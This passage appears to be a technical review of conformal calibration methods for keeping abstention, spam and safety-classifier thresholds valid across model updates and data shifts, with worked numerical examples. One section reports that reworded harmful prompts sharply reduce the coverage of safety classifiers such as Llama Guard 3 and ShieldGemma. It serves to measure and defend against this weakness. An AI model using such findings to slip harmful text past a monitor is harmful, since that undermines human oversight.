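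Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, work out how large the loss can be. If u of the calibration cases were used to fit the score, f were not, and the threshold is the rth smallest score, coverage can fall to

(r − u) / (f + 1)

With the usual 200 calibration questions, the threshold is the 181st smallest score, which guarantees at least 90 percent coverage. If 100 of those questions were in the fine-tuning data, all 100 could score lower than any unseen question. In that worst case, the threshold is the 81st smallest of the 100 unseen scores, and coverage falls to 81/101, or 80.2 percent. To restore the guarantee, the operator has to raise the threshold to the 191st score, which in the worst case is the threshold the 100 unseen questions would have given alone. If only 20 questions leaked, coverage could fall to 89.0 percent. If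 all 200 leaked, no finite threshold guarantees 90 percent coverage.

Reusing calibration data can lower the probability of passing slightly below its target even when nobody trains on the data. Yang and colleagues study decisions made in stages, where the cases that pass one threshold are used to set the next. In one simulation, each case is a random number between 0 and 1. The first stage should keep the lower half and the second stage the upper half of what is left, so a new number should pass both with a probability of at least 0.25. With 40 calibration numbers, the first threshold is the 21st smallest, and 21 numbers survive, including the one that set the threshold. The second threshold is the 11th largest of these survivors, which is the 11th smallest of the original 40. The 40 numbers create 41 gaps, and a new number is equally likely to fall in any of them. It passes both stages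 if it falls in one of the ten gaps between the 11th and 21st numbers, so its probability of passing is 10/41, or about 0.244, instead of at least 0.25.

Over 100,000 simulated draws, sharing data between stages gave 0.2437, below the target, while using separate data for each stage gave 0.2732. The shortfall arises because the number that set the first threshold always passes it, while a new number may not. Leaving the threshold-setting number out of the second stage gives 11/41, or 0.268, which meets the target.

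The effect shrinks in proportion as the calibration set grows, and would be about 0.1 percentage points with 200 numbers. In a more ordinary simulation of stock levels in a supply chain, Yang and colleagues reused 1,200 cases at all three stages and reached 82.0 percent against a target of 81.8. Using a separate set of 400 cases for each stage gave the same result. But when they divided only 300 cases among ten stages, about 32 of 50 runs had at least one stage with too few cases to set a finite threshold.

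Their stages are successive requirements on the same case, not successive releases of a language model, and they tested on inventory and bicycle-rental data. The rank argument still applies to model releases because it doesn't depend on what produced the scores. They also propose keeping one calibration set for as long as the scores don't depend on it, and collecting a new one after each refit that depends on the old one. This compromise would suit model releases.

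### E-values and one calibration set

*When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?* (Balinsky and Balinsky, 2025) approaches reuse through e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if a hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. By Markov's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the e-value reaches 1/α is at most α. A correct answer's uncertainty score, divided by the true average score of correct answers, has an average of exactly 1. The score therefore exceeds that true average divided by α with probability at most α.

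The true average is unknown, so they estimate it from the calibration set and add a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs and calibrated it on 5,000 images. The average score was 0.158, and adding a margin of 0.02 gives an estimate of 0.178, which is at least the true average with about 98 percent confidence. For a 20 percent error rate, the threshold is 0.178/0.2, or 0.89. If the estimate is at least the true average, the guarantee holds for every later image, rather than on average over calibration sets the operator might have drawn.

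On the other 5,000 images, 4,150 sets contained a single label, and none was empty. Balinsky and Balinsky do not report coverage, but every nonempty set contains the classifier's preferred label, so coverage was at least about 86 percent, the classifier's accuracy, against a target of 80 percent. Markov's inequality is loose, so for a 10 percent error rate the threshold would be 1.78. No score can exceed 1, so every set would contain all ten labels. With only 200 calibration images, the margin for the same confidence grows to 0.1, and the threshold is above 1 even for a 20 percent error rate.

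The ordinary quantile rule can provide the same kind of guarantee more efficiently. With 5,000 examples, an operator who aims for about 81.2 percent coverage gets at least 80 percent with 98 percent confidence, according to the Beta distribution.

The experiment covers many predictions by one fixed classifier, not a series of versions. Each new version has its own scores and average, and each estimate has its own 1.8 percent chance of being too low. If the average score stayed the same, dividing that chance by twelve would raise the margin from 0.02 to about 0.025 and the threshold from 0.89 to 0.92.

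*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) covers calibration sets that grow over time. Its guarantee holds with high probability at any point as examples arrive, so an operator could add questions each week and reset the threshold without starting a new correction. However, updating the model's weights would still change every score in the set.

### Old answers with new weights

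A new model's free-form answers need new grades, but the old grades are still correct for the old text. An operator could therefore keep the old graded answers and weight each one by the probability the new model gives it, divided by the probability the old model gave it.

Suppose the old model, asked 100 times for the capital of Australia, wrote "Canberra" 80 times and "Sydney" 20 times, and the new model would write them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Each "Canberra" gets a weight of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and each "Sydney" gets 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. The 20 wrong answers then count as 10 out of 100, which is the new model's error rate. The new model only has to read the stored answers and compute their probabilities, and the same pass gives new confidence scores based on logprobs. This is called off-policy calibration, because the answers come from one policy (a way of choosing what to write)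 and the threshold is for another. The weights depend on the two models, whereas time-decaying weights depend on an example's age.

The method cannot detect an error that the old model never made. If the new model sometimes answers "Melbourne" and that answer is not among the stored ones, the estimate leaves out those mistakes. The operator also needs the probabilities from both models, so the method cannot be used with a hosted model that does not return them.

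#### Why the weights become unreliable

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences between the models multiply. If the new model makes each token of a 100-token answer 5 percent more likely, the whole answer becomes 131 times as likely. A few stored answers can then dominate the estimate. If one of 200 answers has a weight of 100 and the others each have a weight of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 4.

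The system's next answer also has a weight, and the operator has to assume that it may be wrong. If the 200 stored weights average 1 and the largest possible weight is 22, the next answer could hold 22/222 of the total, or 9.9 percent. That would use up nearly all of a 10 percent error limit, even if all 200 stored answers were right. If the largest possible weight were 50, the share could reach 20 percent, and the limit could not be met even if every stored answer were right. Similarly, Lin and colleagues note that very uneven weights can make a prediction set include every possible output, which is valid but useless.

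*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) measured this trade-off in a frozen model that predicts the effects of a robot's actions. As the mix of actions moved away from the calibration data, ordinary calibration lost coverage. At one strength of shift, weighting recovered 35.9 percentage points of coverage. But as the weights became more concentrated, the effective sample size fell and the prediction intervals widened.

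#### Calibrating a filtered model from unfiltered answers

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) tested off-policy calibration on a full-size language model, with a much simpler change between the two policies. The old policy is the unmodified model, and the new one is the same model restricted to answers whose confidence score passes a threshold. A separate model, GPT-4o, rates each claim in an answer, and the score is the product of those ratings.

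Each passing answer's weight is one divided by the share of the model's probability that passes the threshold. If half of the probability passes, each passing answer becomes twice as likely and has a weight of 2. If 1 percent passes, the weight is 100. The share has to be estimated from a few samples. With 20 answers per question and a share of 1 percent, there is an 82 percent chance that no answer passes, which makes the estimate zero divided by zero.

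Emmenegger and colleagues solve this by adding an abstention that always passes and has a fixed probability of 10 percent before filtering. The passing share is then at least 10 percent, and no weight exceeds 10. Suppose 10 of 20 answers to a question pass and 2 of those are wrong. The estimated error for that question is

(0.9 × 2/20) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 10/20) = 0.09 / 0.55

or 16.4 percent. Like selective risk, this estimate can rise when the threshold becomes stricter. They therefore replace it with the highest value at that threshold or any stricter one, then choose the most permissive threshold at which the average over all questions, with a small correction for the new question, stays within the limit.

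They tested the method on a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. On the biographies, the measured share of factual output met its target at every level, although the labels came from an automatic judge, GPT-5.4. The guarantee is exact for a system that samples 20 answers to each new question and chooses among those that pass. For a system that samples directly from the filtered model, the guarantee holds only in the limit of many samples.

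The experiment does not show that the method works across model updates. Both policies use the same weights, so the only unknown is the share of outputs that pass. After fine-tuning, the ratio changes with every token, and abstaining at a fixed rate does not limit it.

#### Limiting how far the new model can depart

Prinster and colleagues limit the ratio by changing how likely the system is to give each answer. They take the new model's probability for the answer or β times the old model's, whichever is lower, and rescale the results to sum to one. The system draws an answer from one of the models and accepts or rejects it at random to match these probabilities. With a small β the system behaves like the old model, and as β grows it can behave more like the new one. They start from the smallest β and raise it, stopping before the weighted error, including a reserve for the next answer, would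 exceed the error limit. The operator can then use the old data but gives up part of the upgrade.

The error provably stays within the limit plus a term that depends on how much β would change if one calibration example were replaced. The proof assumes that the old model meets the limit and that the mix of questions stays the same. It also needs exact weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments use approximations.

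The only language model they reweighted was a version of Pythia with 14 million weights. It generated synthetic 32-token sequences in a task meant to resemble protein design. More than 80 percent of its sequences eventually broke the task's rules without control, but the rate followed the chosen limit when control was applied. The search for good sequences improved at limits above 60 percent, which are far too loose for an abstention system. They also tested filtering false claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's medical answers, but without reweighting or changing the model.

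### A few new labels for an old model

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, start from a classifier trained on a large historical dataset, such as a fraud detector, that now faces a different population. Retraining it may take more labels than the operator has. They keep the old classifier and train a small audit model to predict when it is wrong:

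1. Collect labelled cases from the new population and split them at random into two parts.
2. Run the old classifier on the first part and mark each of its predictions right or wrong.
3. Train the audit model to predict those marks, using the case itself and signals such as the old classifier's confidence.
4. Turn the audit model's output into label probabilities. If the old classifier chooses "fraud" and the audit model gives it a 70 percent chance of being right, the probabilities are 0.7 for "fraud" and 0.3 for "not fraud".
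5. Compute uncertainty scores from these probabilities on the second part, and set the threshold with the usual quantile rule.

The coverage guarantee requires the second part to be exchangeable with future cases and both models to stay fixed. It needs no assumption about how the population changed, and it holds even if the audit model is poor, though the sets may then be large. The old data contribute only through the classifier trained on them. Zhou and colleagues do not pool old calibration labels with new ones.

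A second version aims for 90 percent coverage both among cases where the old classifier is reliable and among cases where it is not. The audit model can put cases in the wrong group, which weakens the guarantee. With an allowed error rate of 10 percent, if the audit model misplaces 5 percent of all cases and a group contains 40 percent of them, coverage in that group may fall short by up to 1.1 × 0.05/0.40, or almost 14 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues report that on synthetic and real datasets the method covered difficult cases substantially better than existing approaches, but produced somewhat larger prediction sets.

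The method is for classifiers with a fixed list of labels, in a setting where the population changes while the model stays the same. Its useful idea for a language-model update is to train the audit model and set the threshold on separate data. Old questions, rescored and regraded with the new model, could train the audit model even if they no longer resemble what users ask, because a poor audit model does not invalidate the threshold. All the new labels could then be used to set the threshold, which matters when there are few of them.

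## Rolling recalibration of a running system

The operator of a long-running service needs a standing procedure for resetting its threshold. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a system that flags suspicious emails. A language model gives each email a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and the system acts only if the score passes a calibrated limit.

To set the limit, the operator scores n emails that people have confirmed as legitimate. For each new email the system then computes

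p = (1 + number of legitimate emails that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

and acts if p is at most α, the tolerated rate of false positives (legitimate emails flagged). With 2,000 legitimate emails and α = 0.01, it acts only if at most 19 of them score as high as the new one. By the rank argument, a new legitimate email meets this condition at most 1 percent of the time on average. The method gives no guarantee about recall, the share of unwanted emails that the system catches.

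Bista and colleagues applied the procedure to two general language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, without fine-tuning. The test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 unwanted ones, mostly ordinary spam. The table compares the calibrated limit with a plain threshold chosen on separate validation emails. Both were set for a false positive rate of 1 percent.

| Model | Threshold | False positives | Recall |
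|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Plain | 4.0 percent | 93.8 percent |
| | Calibrated | 0.8 percent | 87.5 percent |
| GPT-4o, one run | Plain | 1.5 percent | 88.7 percent |
| | Calibrated | 0.1 percent | 56.4 percent |
| GPT-4o, average of three runs | Plain | 1.9 percent | 88.2 percent |
| | Calibrated | 0.5 percent | 73.2 percent |

Calibration lowered Claude's recall by 6.3 points. In a batch of 10,000 emails, 200 of them unwanted, false positives would fall from 392 to 78, but missed unwanted emails would rise from about 12 to 25. Bista and colleagues consider the loss of recall unacceptable for a single run of GPT-4o and would reject the model for this purpose.

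GPT-4o did badly because it gave only ten different scores across all the emails, which left few places to set the threshold. One threshold flagged 0.1 percent of legitimate emails and the next flagged 1.5 percent, which is over the target. Running the model three times at a nonzero temperature and averaging the scores gave 105 different values and allowed a better threshold. Randomness alone did not help, since a single run at that temperature caught only 28.5 percent of the unwanted emails.

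The plain threshold's fourfold overshoot with Claude is too large to be sampling error, because a measured rate of 1 percent on 1,705 legitimate validation emails has a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point. Claude gave only 11 different scores, so a more likely explanation is that many emails shared the score at the cut-off and the plain rule flagged them all. A stricter rule for ties might have removed much of the overshoot without conformal calibration. In the same test, a fine-tuned BERT, a small text classifier, gave 1,176 different scores and had 0.8 percent false positives with the plain threshold and 0.6 percent with the calibrated one.

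Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the complete scorer, then rescoring and recalibrating after any change to the model or the prompt, before the new version goes live. The scorer includes the averaging across runs, so going from three runs to two also counts as a change. They did not test an update, but they did set limits on one collection of legitimate emails and apply them to another. BERT's false positive rate reached 2.1 percent in one direction, and GPT-4o's reached 1.7 percent in the other. Claude's stayed below 1 percent in both.

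### A routine for a planned update

The same rule can be extended to a system that answers questions or abstains:

1. Freeze the new version. Record the weights, prompt, precision, temperature, number of samples, score formula and grader.
2. Check the stored questions. Remove any that appear in the new training data, correct reference answers that are out of date, and add recent questions if the mix has changed.
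3. Rescore and regrade. Run the stored questions through the new version and grade its answers. For a fair comparison, use the same grader for both versions.
4. Refit the threshold with a rule chosen in advance, for example the scan that starts at the strictest threshold and stops at the first one that fails.
5. Compare selective risk and participation with those of the old version on the same questions.
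6. Release the new version with its new threshold, or hold it back. Keep the old version and its threshold available in case of problems.

Suppose the operator has 400 stored questions and wants 95 percent confidence that at most 10 percent of answers are wrong.

| Version | Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Selective risk | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 240 | 12 | 5.0 percent | Yes |
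| New | Old | 280 | 36 | 12.9 percent | No |
| New | New | 200 | 12 | 6.0 percent | Yes |

The new version barely passes, because its 12 errors in 200 answers are the most that the Clopper-Pearson bound allows. Participation falls from 60 to 50 percent, so the system sends people another 1,000 of every 10,000 questions. Whether to release the new version depends on what the operator gains elsewhere, such as lower cost or better answers on hard questions. The operator should set a minimum participation rate before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever rate it achieved.

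Medical regulation has a similar practice. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that developers of AI medical devices describe their planned changes, how they will develop, validate and implement them, and what effect they expect. The FDA reviews the plan with the device application, so the developer does not have to file again for each change the plan covers. Such a plan could include refitting a threshold, although the FDA's summary of the guidance does not mention thresholds.

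#### While there are too few labels

After a change of task or language, the operator may have almost no suitable questions. With fewer than 29 accepted answers, no threshold can pass a 10 percent error limit. The email system's smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of legitimate emails, so with fewer than 99 of them it cannot act at a 1 percent limit.

Recalibrating with only the minimum number of emails gives unstable results. Bista and colleagues recalibrated BERT with random subsets of the legitimate emails. With 100 emails, the false-positive rate averaged 0.6 percent with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so some of the limits produced rates above the 1 percent target. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points. They recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate emails, and having people review everything until the operator has that many.

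If the old version is still available, it can keep serving users with its own threshold, which remains valid as long as the questions have not changed. The new version can answer the same questions in the background, and people grade a random sample of its answers. If the provider has retired the old version, all the questions have to go to people.

The sample has to include questions on which the new version would abstain. An operator who grades only the answers that users see cannot tell how a looser threshold would perform. Bista and colleagues point out a similar bias in emails confirmed as legitimate. The system cleared these emails, analysts reviewed them or customers reported them as genuine, and each route favours certain kinds of email. Bista and colleagues suggest matching the calibration set to incoming mail on features such as whether full headers are present.

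### Updating the threshold every week

The routine assumes that the operator can freeze a version, which is impossible with a hosted service that the provider keeps upgrading, such as OpenAI's moderation model. One alternative is to continuously grade a random sample of cases and adjust the threshold based on the results.

To see how well this works after a model switch, suppose an operator grades 100 questions a week and wants 90 percent coverage, meaning that the answer set includes the correct answer for 90 percent of questions. The old model's uncertainty scores for correct answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the threshold is 0.90. The new model is less certain of correct answers, and the share of them that score q or less is q⁵. On the day of the switch, coverage therefore falls to 0.90⁵, or about 59 percent. The new model needs a threshold of about 0.979 to reach 90 percent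 coverage.

#### A sliding window

The simplest method sets the threshold from the most recent scores, for example the last 500, and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. One week after the switch, the window contains 400 scores from the old model and 100 from the new one. The threshold is the value of q at which

0.8q + 0.2q⁵ = 0.90

which is about 0.941. Coverage for the new model is then 0.941⁵, or 74 percent. The window takes five weeks to clear the old scores. With a window of 200, it takes two weeks, but the threshold varies more by chance.

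Mixing answers from the old and new models in one window can also make the new model's selective risk appear to meet a limit that it fails. Suppose the window holds 200 accepted answers, 100 from the old model with two errors and 100 from the new model with ten. The combined 12 errors in 200 pass a 10 percent limit, but the new model's ten errors in 100 fail, because the bound allows at most four errors in 100 answers.

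#### Weights that decay with age

A window gives full weight to a score until it drops out. In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, Barber and her co-authors propose reducing the weight gradually as a score ages. The most recent score has weight ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on, with ρ slightly below 1. The threshold is again a weighted quantile, in which the new question has a weight of 1.

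The authors choose the weights in advance, without looking at the data, and prove that

coverage loss ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the data and the one that results if example i and the new question trade places. If the examples are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the method loses no coverage. Old examples may have a dᵢ close to 1, but their small weights limit the damage.

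For a sudden change k examples ago, the bound is at most ρᵏ. The same bound applies to a model switch if we treat each stored score as one data point. With ρ = 0.99, the value in the paper's experiments, the possible loss is 37 points after 100 new scores, 13 after 200 and 5 after 300. It drops below one point after 459 scores, which takes more than four weeks in the example. A window is the special case with weights of 1 inside and 0 outside. For a window of 500, the bound still allows a loss of 80 points after the first week. The actual losses in the example are much smaller, at 4 points for the weights and 16 for the window.

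Decaying weights make the threshold noisy, as a short window does. With ρ = 0.99, the effective sample size is about 199 however long the history is, so the threshold is about as noisy as one set from the last 200 scores.

In a simulation of 2,000 observations, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changed suddenly twice. Ordinary conformal prediction averaged 83.5 percent coverage against a target of 90 percent, and the decaying weights raised this to 88.4 percent. When the prediction model also gave more weight to recent data, average coverage was 90.6 percent, but it was too high for a while after each change because the refitted model was already accurate again while the method still counted large errors from before the change. An operator who upgrades to a better model would likewise see unnecessary abstentions in the following weeks.

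#### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold after every outcome instead. The system uses a working error rate αₜ in place of the target α and takes the 1 − αₜ quantile of the stored scores as the threshold. After each graded question, it sets

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the correct answer and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits and one miss cancel out.

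When errors jump from 10 to about 40 percent, the working rate falls by an average of 0.01 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.003 per graded question. In the example, it has to fall from 0.10 to 0.021 to reach the correct threshold, which would take about 26 questions at that speed. But errors become rarer as the threshold loosens, so the adjustment slows. The error rate takes about 46 questions to fall to 15 percent and about 80 to fall to 11 percent. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, both question counts double.

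The table shows coverage in the example, ignoring random variation. In the last column, the operator has run the 500 stored questions through the new model on the day of the switch.

| Weeks after the switch | Window of 500 | Window of 200 | Weights, ρ = 0.99 | Adaptive, γ = 0.01 | Rescored window of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 90 |
| 1 | 74 | 84 | 86 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 81 | 90 | 89 | 90 | 90 |
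| 3 | 85 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 88 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Adaptive inference recovers fastest of the methods that do not rescore, but a larger step size makes coverage less steady. With γ = 0.01 and the old model, coverage would have a standard deviation of about 2 points from chance alone. After the switch, the standard deviation would rise to 4 to 5 points, because the stored scores still come from the old model and a small change in the working rate now has a larger effect on coverage.

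Gibbs and Candès prove that over any T graded questions, the average error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting value. This holds whatever happens to the data, including a change of model halfway through. The proof uses the fact that αₜ can never fall far below zero. Once it is negative, the set includes every possible answer, so the system cannot miss and αₜ has to rise again. For α₁ = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, the bound is 91/T, so a guarantee to within one point takes 9,100 graded questions, or 91 weeks in the example.

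*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the stream. A system could meet it by missing every answer for one week in ten and none in the other nine. If the system can abstain, an operator can count each wrong answer as an error. The method then still limits the share of all questions answered wrongly, but it doesn't limit selective risk, because abstentions count as successes.

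In tests on share prices, prediction intervals for daily volatility stayed close to 90 percent coverage on all 12 stocks when the error rate was adjusted over time. With a fixed error rate, coverage fell well below the target on some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The outcome for a stock is known the next day at no cost, while a person may have to grade a language model's answer. An operator who grades 100 questions a week out of 10,000 would serve about 4,600 questions before the 46th grade arrived.

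#### Rescoring on the day of the switch

Rescoring removes the delay because the operator does not have to wait for new questions. In the example, the operator runs the 500 stored questions through the new model before release and finds a threshold of about 0.979, which gives 90 percent coverage from the first user. This takes 500 model calls, plus 500 new grades if the answers are free-form. The window, the weights or the adaptive rule can then start from the new scores and adjust to slower changes in what users ask.

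To rescore old examples, the operator has to store the questions and reference answers, not just the scores. A company that must delete customers' messages after 30 days can rescore only what it still has. It could ask some customers for permission to keep examples, or write substitutes, but the calibration questions may then no longer be a fair sample.

A store that keeps only the latest questions can also lose rare subjects, much as Shihab and colleagues lost coverage on earlier tasks when they reset the threshold using only the latest task. The operator should set aside some questions from every important subject. If a provider may change the model without notice, the operator can use the cheap change alarms that Chauvin and colleagues developed to decide when to rescore.

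### Adapting without new labels

Safety classifiers, which screen text for harmful content, rarely get correct labels in time to reset a threshold. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether a system with fixed classifiers could adapt by itself when the incoming text changed. A monitor compared recent scores with a reference sample. It gave a valid alarm in 86.8 percent of 800 simulated runs and no false alarm on matching harmless text. With a window of 100 texts, the alarm came on average about 40 texts after the change.

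After an alarm, the system would reweight its 300 calibration examples instead of requesting labels. Leong trained a simple model to distinguish old texts from new ones by their embeddings and gave more weight to calibration texts that resembled the new ones. The table shows coverage in percent for two kinds of new text, with a target of 90. Each figure after the change comes from 200 examples.

| Classifier | Before the change | Harmful prompts from public collections: unadapted | Reweighted | Reworded harmful prompts: unadapted | Reweighted |
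|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91 | 82.5 | 98.5 | 39.5 | 78.5 |
| Text-Moderation | 88 | 79 | 81 | 36.5 | 37 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89 | 54 | 56 | 17.5 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5 | 69 | 76.5 | 19 | 19.5 |

Adaptation recovered 16 and 39 points for DeBERTa, a small classifier that Leong had fine-tuned. It barely helped Text-Moderation, a classifier of the same size, or Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion weights. ShieldGemma, which has 9 billion weights, gained 7.5 points on one kind of text and almost none on the other.

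The embeddings of these classifiers have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, too many to fit a reliable model with a few hundred examples. The simple model could separate old texts from new ones perfectly, so it judged every calibration text to be unlike the new ones. Leong's method limits weights to between 0.1 and 10, and all 300 examples got 0.1. Because the weights were equal, they left the calibration data unchanged. The effective sample size was still 300, so an operator who checked only that figure would miss the failure.

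Even the small gains may not come from adaptation. The method gives the new text a weight of 1, while the 300 examples together weigh only 30. To reach 90 percent of the total weight of 31, the threshold has to admit 93 percent of the calibration examples. This makes the prediction sets larger no matter how the text has changed.

Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised coverage for both large models on the prompts from public collections, from 55.5 to 88.5 percent for Llama Guard and from 69 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's weights became equal again, and with 128, both models' weights did. Leong did not measure coverage after compression on the reworded prompts, where the losses were larger.

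The gains are hard to interpret because all the calibration examples were harmless and all the new texts were harmful. Scores on harmless texts, however weighted, do not show how a classifier will score harmful ones. There are also only two labels, so a system can reach full coverage by putting both in every set, which in Leong's design means always abstaining. Leong did not measure how often the sets contained both labels, so DeBERTa's coverage of 98.5 percent, higher than before the change, may mean that it abstained much more often. The study is a preprint by a single author, who corrected 19 points in the previous version, so these results need independent confirmation.

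The same reweighting would work across a model switch only if the operator first reran the stored texts through the new model. The old and new models produce different embeddings, so a model trained to tell the two sets apart would mostly detect which classifier had produced them. Rerunning the texts gives comparable embeddings and the new scores needed to set the threshold.

The alarm's threshold also needs recalibration. Leong first set it for DeBERTa using harmless prompts from one source. On harmless text from five sources, including creative writing and computer code, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of that text lowered the rate to 2.6 percent. After an update, the operator therefore has to rebuild the alarm's reference scores as well as the abstention threshold, or the alarm will keep comparing the new model with the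 old one.
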